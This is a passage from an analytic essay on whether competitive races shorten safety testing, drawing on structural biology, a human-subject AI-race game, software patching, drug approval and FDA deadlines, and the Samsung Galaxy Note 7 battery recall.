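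The small drop in checks is surprising given a one-third cut in time. Scientists may plan to work longer hours or cut other parts of the project. They may also do the same checks less thoroughly, which a list of completed checks wouldn't record, and neither would a firm's list of completed safety tests. People may also be reluctant to admit they would skip a check. Only about one in twelve of the scientists contacted for the wider survey completed it.

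### Paying to redo rushed work

Other teams eventually repaired much of the damage. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version that anyone later deposited, about three-quarters of the quality gap disappeared. But the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years and usually required a new experiment.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost roughly $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Under other assumptions about the cost per structure, the range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figures probably overstate the cost of racing, because they count every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original.

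### Losing costs less than scientists think

A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), measured what a team loses by coming second. It examined 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had deposited their structure before either result became public. The losing team's paper was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but it was 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the field's top ten journals and received 21 percent fewer citations. Losers still got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, so these races were far from winner-take-all.

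Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 915 structural biologists and compared their average answers with the archive's records.

| | What scientists expected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after one's own paper is submitted | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 66% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

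Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes a later version of the survey with a similar result.

Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 15 percent of citations based on the scientists' estimates, and less than 1 percent based on the records. The real risk over a whole project is higher, because the 3 percent figure covers only the last few months. Still, the survey suggests that exaggerated fears could drive much of the rushing. Managers could overestimate the value of a lead in the same way.

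Reputation also affects how citations are divided. A well-known lab racing a little-known one received 66 percent of the pair's citations when it won and 53 percent when it lost. A strong reputation therefore works somewhat like Teece's complementary assets, since its owner can come second and still do well. Winning raised either lab's share by 13 percentage points, which was a bigger proportional gain for the little-known lab.

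Some teams lost the race after collecting their data but before depositing a protein structure. They took 1.3 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing, and they tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. Once the race was over, they had less to gain from hurrying and more reason to offer something new.

Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid such races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein to them. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. More recently, some journals have promised to treat papers from teams that narrowly lost a race the same as papers from teams that won.

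### An AI race played for money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a simplified race between technology companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They paired online participants. In each round, both players chose between a Safe move, which advanced them one step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and always paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

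The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules give players an incentive to abandon restraint. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 60 percent. Two players who always move Safe tie and earn 59 units each, while two who always move Unsafe can expect about 27 each. But a single Unsafe move against a player who always moves Safe wins the whole prize, with less than a 7 percent chance of a setback. Even if the maximum risk is 90 percent, that chance is only 10 percent.

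Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected fewer Unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a player's general willingness to take risks to predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players moved Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

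They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that players reacted to each other. In the two fullest statistical models, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply from a player who had just moved Safe. In a separate analysis that followed the registered plan more closely, the effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

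The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind was significantly linked to Unsafe moves in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048), but not in the other (p = 0.113), which differs only in leaving out the player's first move. Both results describe what players did after a round in which both players had moved Safe. Among players who had just moved Unsafe, those further ahead were instead more likely to move Unsafe again. In the simpler models, which average over these situations, being ahead was linked to slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly at the 5 percent level.

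The experiment is therefore better evidence that players copy a rival's risk-taking than that followers are more reckless than leaders. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm its users and other people too.

### From scientists to firms

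Hill and Stein's theory applies outside structural biology if people agree on which projects are valuable, losing a race is costly, and quality improves steadily with time spent on the work. AI development seems to meet the first two conditions, at least partly. Whether it meets the third depends on the type of test. A developer can run a fixed set of test questions faster by using more computers, but outside experts looking for unknown faults may need several weeks with the finished model.

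Scientists face few consequences for publishing a poor protein structure, but firms that sell a dangerous product may face lawsuits and recalls. Firms can also employ testers who don't share in the reward for launching early, much as the structural-genomics groups had little to gain from publishing first.

In other ways, firms may be under less pressure to be careful. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but customers usually can't tell how well a firm has tested its product. Other scientists can also replace a poor structure before it does much damage, whereas a faulty product may hurt people before anyone finds the fault. Studies of drug safety after approval measure that kind of harm more directly.

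### When competition makes firms fix faults faster

Competition can also lead software companies to take better care of their products. Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied security flaws shared by several vendors' products. They found that competition, which they measured by the number of vendors sharing a flaw, led vendors to release patches (updates that fix the flaw) faster. Vendors responded to rivals in their own market and also to vendors in other markets that shared the flaw. A likely reason for the second effect is that one vendor's patch can alert attackers to the same flaw in everyone else's products.

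For web browsers, by contrast, Jo (2024) found in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* that vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, although the effect was weaker when a vendor was too dominant. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a market can have few vendors while many products share a flaw. Browsers are also free, so their makers earn money mainly from advertising and can't compete on price.

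Neither study measured testing before launch. Competing on speed can make products safer once a flaw is known, because a vendor protects its customers by acting quickly. Before launch, however, the vendor has to take time to look for flaws that may not exist, which competing on speed discourages.

The ability to patch can even encourage firms to launch too early. In the economic model of *Sell First Fix Later*, a vendor that invests more in patching enters the market sooner with a buggier product. Sending the same patch to a million customers costs little more than sending it to a thousand, so the vendor gains by selling first and fixing bugs once it has more customers. Removing competition also has a drawback in this model, because a monopolist releases a product with fewer bugs but later than would be best for society.

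## Drugs: whether later entrants are tested less

Unlike software vendors, drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can launch a product. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) describes the usual route to approval. Phase I trials give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, mainly to find side effects. Phase II trials test up to a few hundred people to see whether it works, and Phase III trials confirm that it is safe and effective in hundreds or thousands. A company that comes second with a new molecule normally has to run all three phases too.

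There is little evidence that later drugs are tested less than the first drug of their kind. They spend about as long in trials, and once on sale they seem to have fewer unexpected safety problems of their own. These comparisons don't show how much testing either group would have had without rivals. Some parts of the process are also rushed, possibly including the weeks before the FDA's own deadlines.

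### Followers that start before the leader finishes

Drugs that work in the same way form a class. The statins, for example, all lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme. The first drug approved in a class is called first-in-class, and later ones are called follow-on drugs.

In the 1970s, the first drug in a class was typically the only one for about ten years. That lead has since become much shorter. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development looked at 40 classes that began between 1998 and 2011 and had more than one drug. The median gap between the first and second approvals was 4.7 years in classes that began by 2004 and 2.3 years in later ones, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. A quarter of second drugs were approved less than six months after the first.

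The time between a class's first and second drugs probably fell by less than the Tufts study found. The researchers seem to have counted drugs on the market by 2014 and left out classes that still had only one. A class that began in 2010 was therefore included only if its second drug followed within about four years, whereas a class from 1998 had sixteen years. An earlier count gave a median of 1.2 years for the late 1990s, perhaps because the slower followers hadn't reached the market yet.

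Mezher (2015) reports in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* how far along in development the later drugs in the Tufts study were when the FDA approved the first drug in their class.

| Stage the later drugs had reached | Classes that began in 1998–2011 | Classes that began in 2005–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 66% | 90% |
| Phase II | 60% | 83% |
| Phase III | 42% | 57% |

The 90 percent figure has the same weakness. A company that waited for the leader's approval in 2008 before starting human trials would rarely have finished by 2014, so the study misses most of the real copiers. But the conclusion about fast followers doesn't depend on that figure. A drug typically takes about eight years to go from first human trial to approval, so one approved two or three years after the leader was almost certainly in trials well before the leader's approval.

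DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, also conclude from five decades of development and patent records that follow-on development is a race rather than imitation. (The conclusion suits the industry, whose critics call follow-on drugs wasteful copies, and its American trade association partly funded the work.) DiMasi also notes that the first-in-class drug often started development later than a rival it beat. A company in the middle of its trials may therefore not know whether it will be the leader or a follower, and both have much the same reason to hurry. Longer tests also reduce a company's lead time most when rivals are developing drugs in parallel.

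### What keeps copies off the market

A patent lasts 20 years from filing. A patent on a molecule stops other companies from selling that molecule, but usually not a different molecule that acts on the same target in the body. It therefore protects a drug much better against copies than against rival drugs being developed at the same time.

Data exclusivity is a separate protection that prevents a company that wants to sell a copy from relying on the pioneer's trial results for a set period after approval. In the United States the period is five years for a conventional new drug and twelve for a biologic (a drug made from living cells or organisms).

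After that, if no valid patent blocks them, other companies can sell generics, which are copies with the same active ingredient. A generic maker doesn't repeat the pioneer's trials. It mainly has to show that its version delivers the same amount of the ingredient into the blood at about the same rate, often in a study of a few dozen healthy volunteers. Since the molecule is the same, the original trials already cover its effects, and repeating them would mean giving some patients a placebo to learn what doctors already know.

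Generics are the only follower drugs that are tested far less. Less testing is also easiest to defend for generics, because the FDA checks that they are the same as the original drug. A follow-on drug with its own molecule doesn't get this shortcut, even if it seems similar to an existing drug.

Drug patents are strong compared with those in other industries, but generic makers often challenge them early. *Predicting patent challenges for small-molecule drugs* examined 210 drugs that the FDA approved between 2007 and 2018. The median drug had six listed patents. Generic makers challenged patents on 57 percent of the drugs in the first year they were allowed to, which for most new drugs begins four years after approval.

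### A patent clock that runs during the trials

Companies usually file for a patent before human trials begin, so the trials use up part of its 20-year term. American law restores some of this time by extending the patent by half of the time spent in trials plus all of the time the FDA spends on its review. The extension can't exceed five years, and it can't leave the drug with more than fourteen years of patent protection after approval.

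Because of these limits, long trials reduce the period of protected sales much more than short ones do. Suppose a company files its patent two years before trials start and the review takes a year. The company gets fourteen years of protected sales whether the trials last six years or eight. If they last ten years, it gets twelve years of protected sales, and if they last twelve, it gets ten. Each year of trials beyond the eighth removes a full year of protected sales at the end, when a successful drug may be selling best.

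In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams examined whether companies invest less in cancer drugs that take longer to test. A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show within months whether a drug prolongs life, while an early-stage or prevention trial may take a decade or more. They found that companies ran more trials in groups of patients who survived for less time. Where the FDA accepted an earlier sign of success than survival, such as blood counts in leukemia, companies had less reason to avoid early-stage disease. Stern cites an early version of this work as evidence that a longer wait between invention and sale weakens the incentive to innovate.

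Patent expiry puts time pressure on leaders and followers alike, and would do so even for a company with no rivals in its class. It is in effect a rival launch whose date is known years ahead. Most of the harm seems to be to the choice of projects, since companies can avoid long trials by not developing the drugs that need them. Data exclusivity has no such effect, because it starts at approval and lasts the full period however long the company tests.

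### Time in trials

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, give the most direct comparison of leaders' and followers' testing. They measured the time from the start of clinical trials to approval for drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. The 53 first-in-class drugs took an average of 9.8 years and the 49 follow-on drugs took 8.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

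The state of the underlying science made a larger difference. McNamee and colleagues tracked the number of papers on each drug's target and treated the target as established once rapid growth in that number had slowed. Drugs that entered trials after that point took 8.5 years on average, compared with 11.5 for those that entered before it. About three-quarters of follow-on drugs entered trials after that point, compared with two-thirds of first-in-class drugs. The small gap in trial time between the two groups may therefore come partly from how much scientists already knew about the targets.

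This is still a fairly rough test. Years in trials don't measure how many patients took the drug or how closely doctors watched them, and they include the time the FDA spent reviewing the application. The follow-on drugs in the sample also weren't followers of its first-in-class drugs, so the drugs being compared didn't face the same disease or the same rivals.

If close rivalry had shortened everyone's trials, they would probably have become shorter as leads shrank. The median in this sample was eight years, which McNamee and colleagues say is in line with earlier reports. I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because regulators' demands and the diseases companies work on have changed over the same decades.

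### Safety problems after approval

Researchers can also judge the tests by what happens after launch, since a problem that appears only then is one the trials missed or the regulator accepted. They often count the drugs that companies withdraw for safety reasons. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that this is a poor measure, because withdrawals are rare and depend on more than how safe the drug is. It proposes counting boxed warnings instead, which are label warnings that a drug carries a significant risk of a serious or life-threatening reaction.

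Ikeda, Kaneko and Narukawa (2020), in *Post‐marketing safety‐related regulatory actions on first‐in‐class drugs*, compared 84 first-in-class drugs with 180 other new drugs that the FDA approved between 2003 and 2013. In a thesis based on the same data, *Postmarketing Risk Evaluation of First-in-class Drugs in the U.S.*, Ikeda explains that a safety action could be a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or another new label warning.

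First-in-class drugs had practically the same odds of a safety action of any kind as the other drugs (odds ratio 0.96, 95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 1.61).

The groups differed when Ikeda and colleagues counted only drug-specific actions, meaning those prompted by harm from the drug itself. They excluded warnings that the FDA had added because of another drug in the class. They also excluded allergies and liver damage, which can happen with almost any drug and are hard to link to how it works. First-in-class drugs had about twice the odds of a drug-specific action (odds ratio 2.06, interval 1.20 to 3.55). For example, if 30 percent of the other drugs had such an action, about 47 percent of first-in-class drugs would. In the thesis, the ratio fell only slightly, to 1.87, after adjustment for other characteristics such as the kind of disease the drug treats.

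On this measure, the later drugs look safer than the pioneers, or at least their risks look less surprising. But most of the 180 other drugs may not have been fast followers. Some may have joined decades-old classes whose risks doctors already knew well. The study compares novel drugs with familiar ones more than it compares first entrants with fast followers.

### Learning from the pioneer, or a fixed standard

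Later drugs in a class may bring fewer safety surprises because the problems have already appeared with the first drug. If the first drug damages the heart, the next company can look for heart damage in its own trials, and the FDA can put a warning on the new drug's label from the first day. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* describes a more systematic method, which uses the known side effects of older drugs to predict those of a new one. Its test set included only drugs with at least one marketed relative that acts on the same target, and a true pioneer has none.

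Another explanation is that the FDA requires every new molecule to pass much the same trials. This can explain why followers do no worse than leaders, but not why they do better. In an industry without a regulator, followers could still learn from the pioneer, but no fixed standard would hold them to the same tests.

Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers sorted the warnings. If a pioneer is found to damage the heart and the FDA adds a warning to every drug in the class, the action counts as drug-specific for the pioneer but as a class effect for a follower, even if the two are equally dangerous. A follower approved after the discovery carries the warning from the start, so it has no new action to count.

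With the painkillers Celebrex and Vioxx, a very fast follower had the worse safety record, and the leader got a warning partly because of it. Celebrex was approved at the end of 1998 as the first drug of its class in the United States, and Vioxx followed about five months later. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. The FDA then asked for a boxed warning about heart risks on Celebrex and a much wider group of painkillers. By contrast, the diabetes drug Rezulin was the first of its class on the American market and left it in 2000 because of liver damage, while later drugs in the class stayed on sale.

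A less noticed result points against the idea that later drugs are safer. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) is mainly about review deadlines, but it also adjusts for how many drugs the FDA had already approved for the same disease. The odds that a new drug would later get a boxed warning were 56 percent higher with each near-tripling of that number. Withdrawals and safety alerts showed no clear link with order of entry. Class-wide warnings may explain the higher odds of a boxed warning, since a drug with many relatives is more likely to share in one. Drugs for the same disease can also belong to different classes, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ikeda's.

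Pioneers may also win approval with less evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, which the company must confirm later, if a drug for a serious disease seems better than what is already available. The first drug of its kind should usually meet that condition more easily than the fourth. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 22 were first-in-class, and 36 later had a safety action, mostly a new warning. Two left the market for safety reasons. The safety figures aren't split by order of entry, so they can't show whether the pioneers did worse.

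### Who waits longer for approval

Review times might show whether the FDA is stricter with earlier or later entrants. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Zucker and colleagues (2010) analyzed 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. Later entrants waited longer, with an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry associated with 3.6 more months of review.

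Zucker and colleagues think it more likely that this pattern arose because the FDA was responding to patients than because established companies had captured the agency and were using it to keep rivals out. Characteristics of the disease explained much of the pattern, while characteristics of the company didn't. Patients have more reason to press for a quick decision when their disease has no treatment than when several similar drugs are already available.

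The difference is small for a close follower. According to Stern, the same research implies that the second entrant's review takes just over a week longer than the first's, or about 1.2 percent. A longer review also isn't necessarily more careful, since the application may spend the extra time in a queue.

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern studied approvals from 1977 to 2007 for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves. The first device in a new product category spent 34 percent longer in approval than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimates that the delay costs a pioneer about 8 percent of the device's expected lifetime revenue.

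The time reviewers need to understand a new technology explained little of the long waits. The FDA sometimes opens a new category for a modified version of a familiar device. In 1997, for example, it created one for some implantable defibrillators with a changed design, although it had known implantable defibrillators since the 1980s. The first devices in such categories still had long waits.

Uncertainty about what the application should contain apparently slowed them down. Drug trials follow a standard pattern, while evidence for a device can come from several kinds of study. The FDA often hasn't settled what it wants when the first application comes in. Stern mentions Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

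Stern also looked at nine types of device for which the FDA published its criteria after some products were on the market. Approval times for the devices that followed fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. For example, the FDA had approved four drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, before it published its criteria for them in 2008. The makers of those stents had in effect helped to set the criteria that later companies could prepare for.

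Strict but vague launch requirements can therefore make following more attractive than going first. Companies short of money seem to respond to this incentive. Their share among pioneers in heart devices was 25 to 52 percent lower than among followers, depending on how Stern defined a shortage of money. Stern's study, published in a journal as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), measures delay rather than safety, and a shorter review doesn't necessarily make devices more dangerous. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarizes evidence that deregulation can make some devices safer.

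### Deadlines for the regulator

Regulators can also face time pressure. Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let it charge companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to meet review deadlines for nine drugs in ten. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory treatment. Other drugs had a deadline of twelve months, which was shortened to ten after 1997. Tens of millions of dollars in fees depended on the FDA meeting its target.

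Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

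Among 337 drugs, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 32, because there were so few cases.

The trials were already over by then, so the deadline can't have shortened them, but it could shorten the time for reading the results and deciding what to do about them. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers skipped consultations with outside experts or rushed the wording of the label, which the agency usually settles at the end. FDA staff raised the same concern in a 2003 survey by federal inspectors.

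In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in a medical journal that drugs approved soon before FDA deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the results from the start and pointed out errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few wrongly recorded warnings can change the result substantially.

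*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalyzed the 2011 study with cleaned data and further adjustments. The link between deadlines and safety was no longer statistically significant, and it changed with the method used. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study by FDA officials of more than 200 drugs. Eleven of them later left the market for safety reasons, and 30 got a boxed warning. Neither trial size nor closeness to the deadline predicted which drugs had these problems.

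Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied the question again in 2017, using 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports that 32 percent of them had a safety event after approval. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline and less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days.

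The last figure suggests that a fast review isn't dangerous in itself. Reviewers can presumably decide quickly on straightforward applications and run up against the deadline on difficult ones, so the difficult drugs would have more problems later even if no one rushed. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, because the 2008 study found more problems among drugs approved near the deadline than among drugs that missed it, which would be expected to include the hardest cases. The studies make a modest deadline effect plausible, but the early estimates look too high.

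None of this is evidence about rivalry between companies, because the FDA's deadline does not depend on how many competitors a drug has. Followers do often get the shorter deadline, however. In the Tufts study, 51.5 percent of the later drugs had priority status.

### Haste inside the company

Companies also face time pressure of their own, which can affect what they submit to regulators. Manuel Hermosilla studied one source of this pressure, the failure of a drug in Phase III, in *Rushed Innovation* (2021). Such a failure leaves a large company with a sudden gap in its plans after years of spending, and many companies try to fill it by buying the rights to a drug that another company is developing. These deals normally take extensive planning, yet Hermosilla found that companies bought more rights within a year of a failure.

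The drugs they bought that year were significantly less likely to reach the market than drugs they bought in normal conditions. Hermosilla traces the problem to the final stage of the deals, where haste may have led to worse contracts. The companies weren't reacting to a rival's launch, so this shows the effect of haste on decisions rather than the effect of competition. It also shows the value of requiring strict approval before sale. A drug that never reaches the market costs its buyer money but doesn't harm the public, whereas in an industry without that requirement some of these rushed purchases might have gone on sale.

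### What companies publish about their trials

Competition has a clearer effect on disclosure than on the trials themselves. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish their trial results. The published version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, estimates that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a company 13 percent less likely to report its results. Kao attributes this to secrecy, since published results also help a company's rivals.

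According to UCLA Anderson Review, Kao's sample covered more than 147,000 Phase II and III trials, and sponsors reported results within two years for only 30 percent of them. Drug companies reported about 25 percent less often than public sponsors such as the National Institutes of Health.

*Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2019) found that companies disclosed less after others had published results of similar trials, particularly where many competing trials were under way. Companies were also more likely to abandon a trial when more of their peers had published closely related results. Abandoning a trial may be sensible, since a rival's failure can show that a drug isn't worth testing on more patients.

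Legal duties change the pattern somewhat. Informa Connect's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes a study of companies that American law requires to post their trial results. Those facing more competition complied sooner, but they also made more extensive changes to their trials' stated objectives. Checking only whether a company posted its results on time would miss these changes, which can be harmless but can also let a company present a disappointing trial as a success.

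In 2017, the United States tightened its rule on publishing trial results. Companies then published more results, and sooner, but they took longer to complete their trials. One likely reason is that each company could now gain by waiting for its rivals' results.

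## Smartphones: yearly launches and private safety certification

In the United States, no regulator approves a phone's battery before sale the way the FDA approves a drug. The main check is a private battery test required by the large mobile carriers, which sell many of the phones. The carriers' trade group, CTIA, oversees the test. Phone makers also copy each other faster than drug companies do, and they all know that Apple launches new iPhones every September. Rivalry can therefore weaken testing more easily for phones than for drugs.

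The industry's best-known failure is the battery fires in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, which many people blame on a race with Apple. There is strong evidence for the physical cause of the fires, but the evidence that Samsung shortened its tests because of the race is mostly secondhand.

### Why phone features spread quickly

*Product Technology Imitation Over the Product Diffusion Cycle* (Giachetti and Lanzolla, 2016) measured how long 13 phone makers took to copy 22 technologies, such as color screens and built-in cameras, that first appeared in British phones between 1997 and 2004. Makers took about 30 to 40 months to copy a new technology when few people owned a mobile phone, and 5 to 10 months once phones were common.

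Makers were quicker to copy technologies that gave phones an entirely new function than those that did a familiar job in a new way, as Bluetooth did when it replaced infrared for sending files. The researchers had expected the opposite. A likely reason is that replacing a technology already in use means changing production lines and retraining staff. If the same is true of smartphones, makers hurry most with the features they have the least experience testing.

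Nokia was also both the leader and the fastest follower. It introduced eight of the 22 technologies, more than any other company, and took an average of 13 months to copy the others. Samsung introduced one and took 28 months. Comparisons of leaders with followers in this industry should therefore compare launches rather than companies.

Giachetti and Lanzolla note that phone makers rarely sued each other over patents in those years, though they don't report how much patents slowed copying. Many of the technologies, including Bluetooth and USB, were industry standards that any maker could license, so patent holders earned fees rather than exclusive use. Phone makers also share suppliers. For instance, Samsung's battery affiliate also made batteries for Apple.

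The study left out smartphones, where patent lawsuits became common only after the iPhone succeeded. In the most famous one, Apple sued Samsung in 2011 for copying the iPhone, and a jury awarded Apple about $1.05 billion the next year. Appeals and retrials went on until 2018, when another jury set the damages at $539 million. About $533 million of that was for design patents, which cover how a product looks, and about $5 million was for patents on software features. Apple won about $120 million in a separate case over software features such as slide-to-unlock. By the time a court banned some Samsung phones in 2016, the models were several years old. Apple's patents, especially those on design, made copying expensive but didn't keep Samsung off the market.

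With so little protection, a maker has to keep launching. Giachetti, Lampel and Li Pira (2017), in *Red Queen competitive imitation in the UK mobile phone industry*, argue that copying feeds on itself. How much a maker copies, and how fast, affects its own sales but also how much and how fast its rivals copy, which affects its sales in turn. (The Red Queen is the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.)

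### Launching ahead of the 2016 iPhone

Samsung launched its first Note, a phone with an unusually large screen, in 2011. It had almost no competition in expensive large-screen phones until Apple released the iPhone 6 Plus in 2014. In 2015, Samsung moved the Note's launch from September to August, a few weeks before the new iPhone.

The main account of what happened in 2016 is *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone* (Lee and Lee), a Bloomberg article based largely on unnamed sources. According to these sources, Samsung's managers heard that the next iPhone would look like the last two and have no striking new features, so they saw an opportunity and brought the Note 7 launch forward. Samsung presented the phone on August 3, ten days earlier in the year than the previous Note, and began selling it on August 19, four weeks before the iPhone 7 went on sale.

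Suppliers said Samsung pushed them harder than usual and kept changing its specifications. Some Samsung employees slept at the office to save commuting time.

The Note 7 also had a more ambitious battery, with a capacity of 3,500 milliampere-hours, up from 3,000 in the previous model. Rivalry can make a product riskier in this way even if the maker tests for as long as before, because a phone with many new parts needs more testing than a modest update.

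### Two recalls

The first phones caught fire within days of the launch. On September 2, Samsung announced that it would replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped. The formal American recall followed on September 15. The notice, CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016), covers about a million phones and lists 92 reports of overheating, including 26 of burns. (The CPSC is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees most consumer goods.)

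Samsung stopped buying Note 7 batteries from its affiliate, Samsung SDI, and relied on its other supplier, Amperex. Fortune (2016) reported that South Korea's standards agency approved the recall plan on September 22 and called the new batteries safe. Within weeks, replacement phones also caught fire.

Samsung stopped making, selling and exchanging the phone on October 10 (Samsung, 2016). Three days later, the American recall grew to 1.9 million phones, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016). That notice lists 23 new reports but only 96 in total, and the number of reported burns fell to 13, so Samsung had presumably dropped some earlier reports.

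The failure cost Samsung $5.3 billion in operating profit, according to Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017). That is a very high price for a four-week lead. In the launch-date formula, a firm that bears most of the damage from a flaw should test for a long time, and Samsung bore most of this damage itself. Its managers therefore probably underestimated the chance of a serious flaw, or overestimated how well their tests would find one, rather than being indifferent to the cost.

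### What the investigations established

Samsung published its findings in January 2017. About 700 of its engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and it had also hired three outside firms to investigate. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017) presented the results from one of them, the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The two suppliers' batteries failed for different reasons. In the first supplier's cells, the pouch was too small for the electrodes, which damaged a corner of the negative electrode. Samsung and Exponent found this damage in every cell they examined. In the second supplier's cells, poor welding left sharp bumps of metal on the positive side. As the battery swelled and shrank with normal charging, the bumps could press through to the negative side and cause a short circuit. Some cells also lacked protective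 tape that would have made this less likely. Exponent found nothing in the rest of the phone that could have caused the fires.

Samsung was paying Exponent, but the South Korean government ran its own investigation and also blamed the batteries. Yoon (2017), in *Gov't confirms Note 7 probe findings*, reports that the government examined only 60 phones and 169 batteries. The government's standards agency concluded that Samsung and its suppliers could have prevented the fires with better process and quality control. American regulators were even less able to match Samsung's work. Kaye (2017), in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, pointed out that Samsung had put more people on this one problem than the whole CPSC employed.

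Samsung's phone chief, Koh Dong-jin, took responsibility for setting the battery's specifications and for failing to find the faults before launch. He was admitting that the testing was inadequate, but he didn't say the iPhone was the reason.

### What reporters and analysts inferred

Reporters and analysts made the link to the iPhone. *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple* (Toh, 2016) quotes an industry analyst who said that companies often shorten testing to get phones out sooner. The analyst thought Samsung might not have tested every way of charging the phone, but was speaking in early September, before anyone outside Samsung had examined the batteries. Samsung replied that it releases products only after completing their development properly.

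Neither this article nor Lee and Lee's gives the length of Samsung's battery tests for the Note 7 or the previous model. The only detail about test time suggests that testing wasn't shortened. A carrier executive said that the carrier's team began testing the phone in May and had the usual amount of time. However, the team concentrated on the antenna and data speeds and didn't find the battery problem.

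The evidence of haste is better for the replacement phones. MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) reports that Samsung partly blamed the rush to replace the first phones. This fits Exponent's finding that the second supplier's early cells were sound and that the welding defect appeared only in later ones. By then, Amperex had to supply batteries for the whole replacement program. The iPhone 7 went on sale during those weeks, which probably added to the pressure, but a recall creates a deadline even without a rival.

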